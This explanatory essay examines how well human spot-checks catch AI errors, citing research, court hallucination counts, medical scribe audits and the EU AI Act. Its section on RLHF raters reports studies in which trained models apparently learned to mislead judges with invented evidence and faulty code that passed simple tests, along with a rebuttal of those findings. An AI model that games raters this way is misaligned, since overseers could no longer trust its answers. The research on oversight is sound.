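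The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many outputs there are. A sample of 373 is about as informative for ten million outputs as for ten thousand, so a small team can monitor a very large system. But spot-checking corrects only the errors it finds. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, 373 random checks with a 40% catch rate will correct about three and leave about 197.

The same problem arises when people check their own answers. If they check a quarter of the wrong answers and catch half of those, they stop 12.5% of the errors and let 87.5% pass. If they checked every answer but still caught only half of the wrong ones, 50% of the errors would pass. If they caught every error they looked at but still checked only a quarter of the wrong answers, 75% would pass.

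The catch rate also depends on how thoroughly people check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in place of a person. The reviewer checked drafts containing figures from company accounts and could look up one line of the original accounts at a time. It caught 32% of the faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. These results come from only 25 faulty drafts at each number of lookups.

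One lookup did so well because the AI reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance would have. A team with time for 900 lookups would therefore catch nearly three times as many errors by making one lookup in each of 900 drafts as by making nine in each of 100. But a draft that passes after one lookup could easily be wrong. People may do worse than the AI reviewer when they make only one lookup, because they tend to look up whatever is easiest to find, such as the traveller's €30,000.

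### Checking only what looks suspicious

Most people don't choose outputs at random. They check the ones that look wrong, which can be an efficient way to find errors but a poor way to estimate how many there are. Suppose an office has 1,000 AI outputs like these:

| How the output looks | Outputs | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Fine | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
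| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes checks only the 100 that look suspicious and finds 20 errors. The true error rate is 5%, but the reviewer would get 20% by dividing by the number of outputs checked, or 2% by dividing by all 1,000. The reviewer can't correct either figure, because the checks provide no information about the other 900 outputs. If those contained 60 errors instead of 30, the reviewer would still find the same 20.

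Suspicion is still useful here, since checking the 100 suspicious outputs finds 20 errors and 100 random checks would find only about five. The reviewer can keep that advantage by checking every suspicious output and a random sample of the rest. Checking 90 of the other 900 would find three errors on average. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 30 errors among the 900, and adding the 20 from the suspicious group gives the true total of 50. The estimate is rough, because a sample this small would miss all 30 errors about 4% of the time.

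*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In one version, people reviewed only the cases that an AI flagged. In the other, they also did ordinary reviews, which could find errors in cases the AI hadn't flagged. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with AI flags alone and 25 with both kinds of review. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review helped even then because the AI couldn't detect some kinds of error. The simulation used assumed catch rates, so the results illustrate the principle but don't show how large the benefit would be in a real office.

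Suspicion may be a much weaker guide to errors in everyday use than in the example. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. An organisation that relies on staff to check "anything that looks odd" may therefore neither find errors efficiently nor get a representative sample of answers.

### When a pass does harm

People who mistake a related source for a supporting one may record an output as verified when it is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer checks all 1,000 but catches 40% of the errors. The reviewer finds eight errors and passes 992 outputs, including 12 wrong ones. The records show an error rate of 0.8%, when the true rate was 2%.

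A pass still lowers the chance that an output is wrong from 2% to 1.2%. The harm comes when others treat it as proof. Suppose a colleague who uses the outputs would catch half of the errors in unchecked work, but only a tenth in work marked as verified. Without the review, the colleague would receive 20 errors and miss ten. With it, the colleague would receive 12 and miss about 11, so the review would take time and make the result slightly worse.

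More generally, a review lets through more errors than it stops if

(1 − reviewer's catch rate) × (1 − colleague's catch rate after a pass) > 1 − colleague's catch rate without a review.

The result in this example depends on how much people relax after seeing a pass, which is a guess. If the colleague still caught 30% of the errors in verified work, only eight or nine would get through, and the review would have helped.

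People can see when an answer hasn't been checked at all, but a tick beside a partly checked answer hides what still needs checking. A reviewer can avoid this by recording which claim they checked and which passage supports it. For the traveller's answer, the record might say that the visa page confirms the €30,000 figure and that nobody has checked whether insurance is mandatory for visitors without a visa.

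### Rare errors are easier to miss

The catch rate, assumed fixed so far, probably falls as errors become rarer. The evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag or a tumour in a mammogram. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

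If 1% of AI outputs were wrong and the people checking them behaved in the same way, they would need 321 checks for a 95% chance of finding an error, assuming the catch rate were still 93%. At the lower catch rate of 70%, they would need 427.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was no target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't clearly change. They seem to have needed stronger evidence before reporting a target, which usually means more misses and fewer false alarms.

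The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because they lacked the necessary data.

Immediate feedback on every image made the shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that people had been right to see nothing. Office reviewers seldom get such feedback, so the rarity of errors may affect them less than it affects people in a laboratory. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who received money and feedback rejected more faulty advice, but the assistant was often wrong. If an assistant is nearly always right, feedback may instead make people less careful.

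None of these studies asked people to compare a written claim with a source, and reading differs from scanning an image. Still, someone who has just approved 50 correct summaries has a similar reason to expect the next one to be correct. In most of the earlier sections' experiments on AI answers, between a third and two-thirds of the answers were wrong. People checking a current chatbot that makes few mistakes could therefore catch a smaller share of them than people did in those experiments.

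Mixing in known errors might keep reviewers alert. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short runs with many targets and feedback made people readier to report targets in the longer runs that followed. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases detected no more cancers than screening each image twice. Even if planted errors don't keep reviewers alert, the share that reviewers find directly measures their catch rate.

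### What gets past professionals

Court filings provide the best public record of AI errors that somebody should have caught. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that mention material made up by AI. By November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

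The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, a little more than halfway through the fourth quarter, he had logged 117. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and says hallucinations are not a major problem in the courts. In Britain, a separate count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 in October, including suspected cases (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

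These counts can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, so the counts are weaker evidence about lawyers than the headlines suggest. They also include only errors that somebody noticed, and invented cases are easier to spot than real ones that don't support the argument. The falling numbers are therefore good evidence that fewer invented cases are reaching the courts, but weak evidence that AI errors in general are becoming less common there.

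*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, Leiske v. Kidd, in which errors survived a correction. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal rules. Within a day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted reworking the brief with AI and not checking the citations, and submitted a replacement. The new brief no longer had the quotation marks, but it still described the cases inaccurately. The lawyer had fixed the part that was easiest to check and left the claims that mattered to the argument.

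Surveys of workers, such as the one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, suggest that workers skip many checks. *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. Such surveys don't show how many of the unchecked outputs were wrong, or whether a colleague checked them later. But the amount of work that needs checking is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are law students, had used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

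Medicine relies on sign-off even more heavily. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes, and a clinician then signs them. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 such notes from three commercial products and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. Many of the failures involved allergies or medication, and some notes of telephone calls recorded the patient's history as if it were a physical examination. The share of notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on what counted as one.

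Clinicians can remove most of these errors if they review every note. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, cites a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is some of the best evidence for sign-off, but it comes from reviewing whole notes, not from spot-checking. The paper also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a clinician with 30 patients a day would spend more than two hours editing and would be under strong pressure to skim.

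### Whether trained reviewers do better

Most findings in the earlier sections come from members of the public, students or crowdworkers answering questions they hadn't chosen. Trained reviewers have several advantages. They often know the subject, which helps because the academics in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues noticed errors mainly when something conflicted with what they knew. Checking is also part of their job, and they may have the source documents and written rules for judging them. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people working under such conditions agreed almost perfectly on whether cited pages supported claims.

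But experts can still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. Rating a lesson takes more judgement than checking a fact, so reviewers who can look up the answer may catch more errors.

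False alarms become a serious burden when errors are rare. If 2% of 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers with these rates would catch about nine of the 20 errors and object to about 98 correct outputs, so only about one objection in twelve would be right. Reviewers who noticed this might become less willing to object, and then miss more errors.

Which findings carry over to experts probably depends on what causes the failure. Experts are less likely than the traveller to misunderstand a rule in their own field. But they are just as likely to run out of time, and Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between professionals and novices in how rare targets affected them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare. A catch rate measured on lay users is therefore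 a poor estimate for experts, but that doesn't mean experts catch nearly everything. An organisation can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in the answers they check.

### Raters who train models

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If raters approve wrong answers that look right, this training can reward answers for looking right. The error rate arithmetic assumes that the share of errors that are hard to spot stays the same, but RLHF could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

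Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and ten computing and engineering students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes to consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and judge each answer, and ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

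After RLHF, the judges approved more answers and programs, although the models were barely more accurate. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that judges caught fell from 59% to 35% with one version of the training and from 53% to 30% with another. The share of faulty programs they caught fell by about 18 percentage points. Some trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

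These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. They reran a corrected version of one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They haven't rerun the others, so the original paper may still be right about those, but it no longer provides good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the more general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

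Later work supports part of that argument. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test set about marketplaces, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. So ratings can rise while answers become more misleading, though this doesn't show how often people accepted wrong answers as a result, which Wen and colleagues tried to measure.

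Raters also have trouble when the text doesn't contain what they need. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read records of AI sessions and judged whether the AI had followed instructions about how to do the work. A majority recognised none of the 15 cases in which it had followed them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately made the task hard. But careful reading can't replace a record of what a system did, just as the traveller can't tell from an answer alone whether the chatbot read the whole visa page.

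*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that identical text had received ratings from one end of the scale to the other. Some of this variation reflects differences in taste, which matter less when raters are checking facts. Asking people to rate the same items twice would show which ratings are too unstable to use.

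### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, as published in 2024, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

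Article 14 doesn't specify how many outputs people must check or how many errors they must catch. The closest it comes is a rule for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Two independent checkers who each caught 40% of errors would together catch 64%. If both accepted the same convincing false matches, the second would catch very few errors that the first had missed.

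These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly delayed the rules without fixing the Act. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would probably not want stricter rules on oversight.

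Even then, Article 14 won't help the traveller, because a general question about a trip isn't a high-risk use. The law mostly leaves people to check everyday chatbot answers themselves.

The best-known criticism of such laws, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), predates the Act. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that called for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He found that most research suggested people couldn't reliably do what the policies asked of them. The policies could therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, create a false sense of security and shift the blame for errors onto the staff who used the algorithms.

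Green proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. He doesn't want governments to drop oversight and let algorithms decide alone.

Green's evidence came mostly from algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can look up the right answer when making the decision. Many claims in AI answers can be checked against a document, so people should be able to judge them more reliably. That also makes Green's demand for evidence easier to meet. An agency could plant errors in a sample of outputs, see how many its staff caught, and publish the result before relying on their checks.

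### Where spot-checking works

Spot-checking works best for measuring a system rather than protecting each person who uses it. Checking a random sample with planted errors shows how often reviewers find real errors and what share of errors they catch. If reviewers find real errors in 0.8% of a large sample, rarely raise false alarms and catch 40% of the planted errors, the true error rate is about 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2%. The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the estimate will be off. The organisation can then decide whether 2% is acceptable or people need to check every output.

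Sharing reports of errors can also make up for low individual catch rates. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 300 people, and each has only a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 95%. If the developer then fixes the problem, later users are protected even if they never check anything. This works only for errors that recur across users, and it doesn't help the people who received the wrong answer before the fix.

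AI tools can raise the catch rate at low cost. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93 because they missed different errors. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers checked 316 mistakes that an AI tool had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83%). The tool also found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

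All seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were omissions from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI tools that check medical notes. A typical tool flagged 16% of notes with an important omission and 12% of notes without one, so its warnings were almost useless. The best method listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. It flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of those without. A human reviewer can use the same method by writing down what an answer ought to cover before reading it.

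An AI checker can go through every output, experts can judge what it flags, and people can check a random sample of the rest to see what it misses. The random sample matters most when the checker and the original system are similar models, because they may make the same mistakes.

For many everyday uses, none of this is necessary. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, people miss 87.5% of the errors, and each missed error wastes a minute. People would lose about one second per answer on average, which is far less than any check would take. If each missed error cost £10,000, the same habits would cost an average of £175 per answer, and it would be worth paying an expert to check every one.
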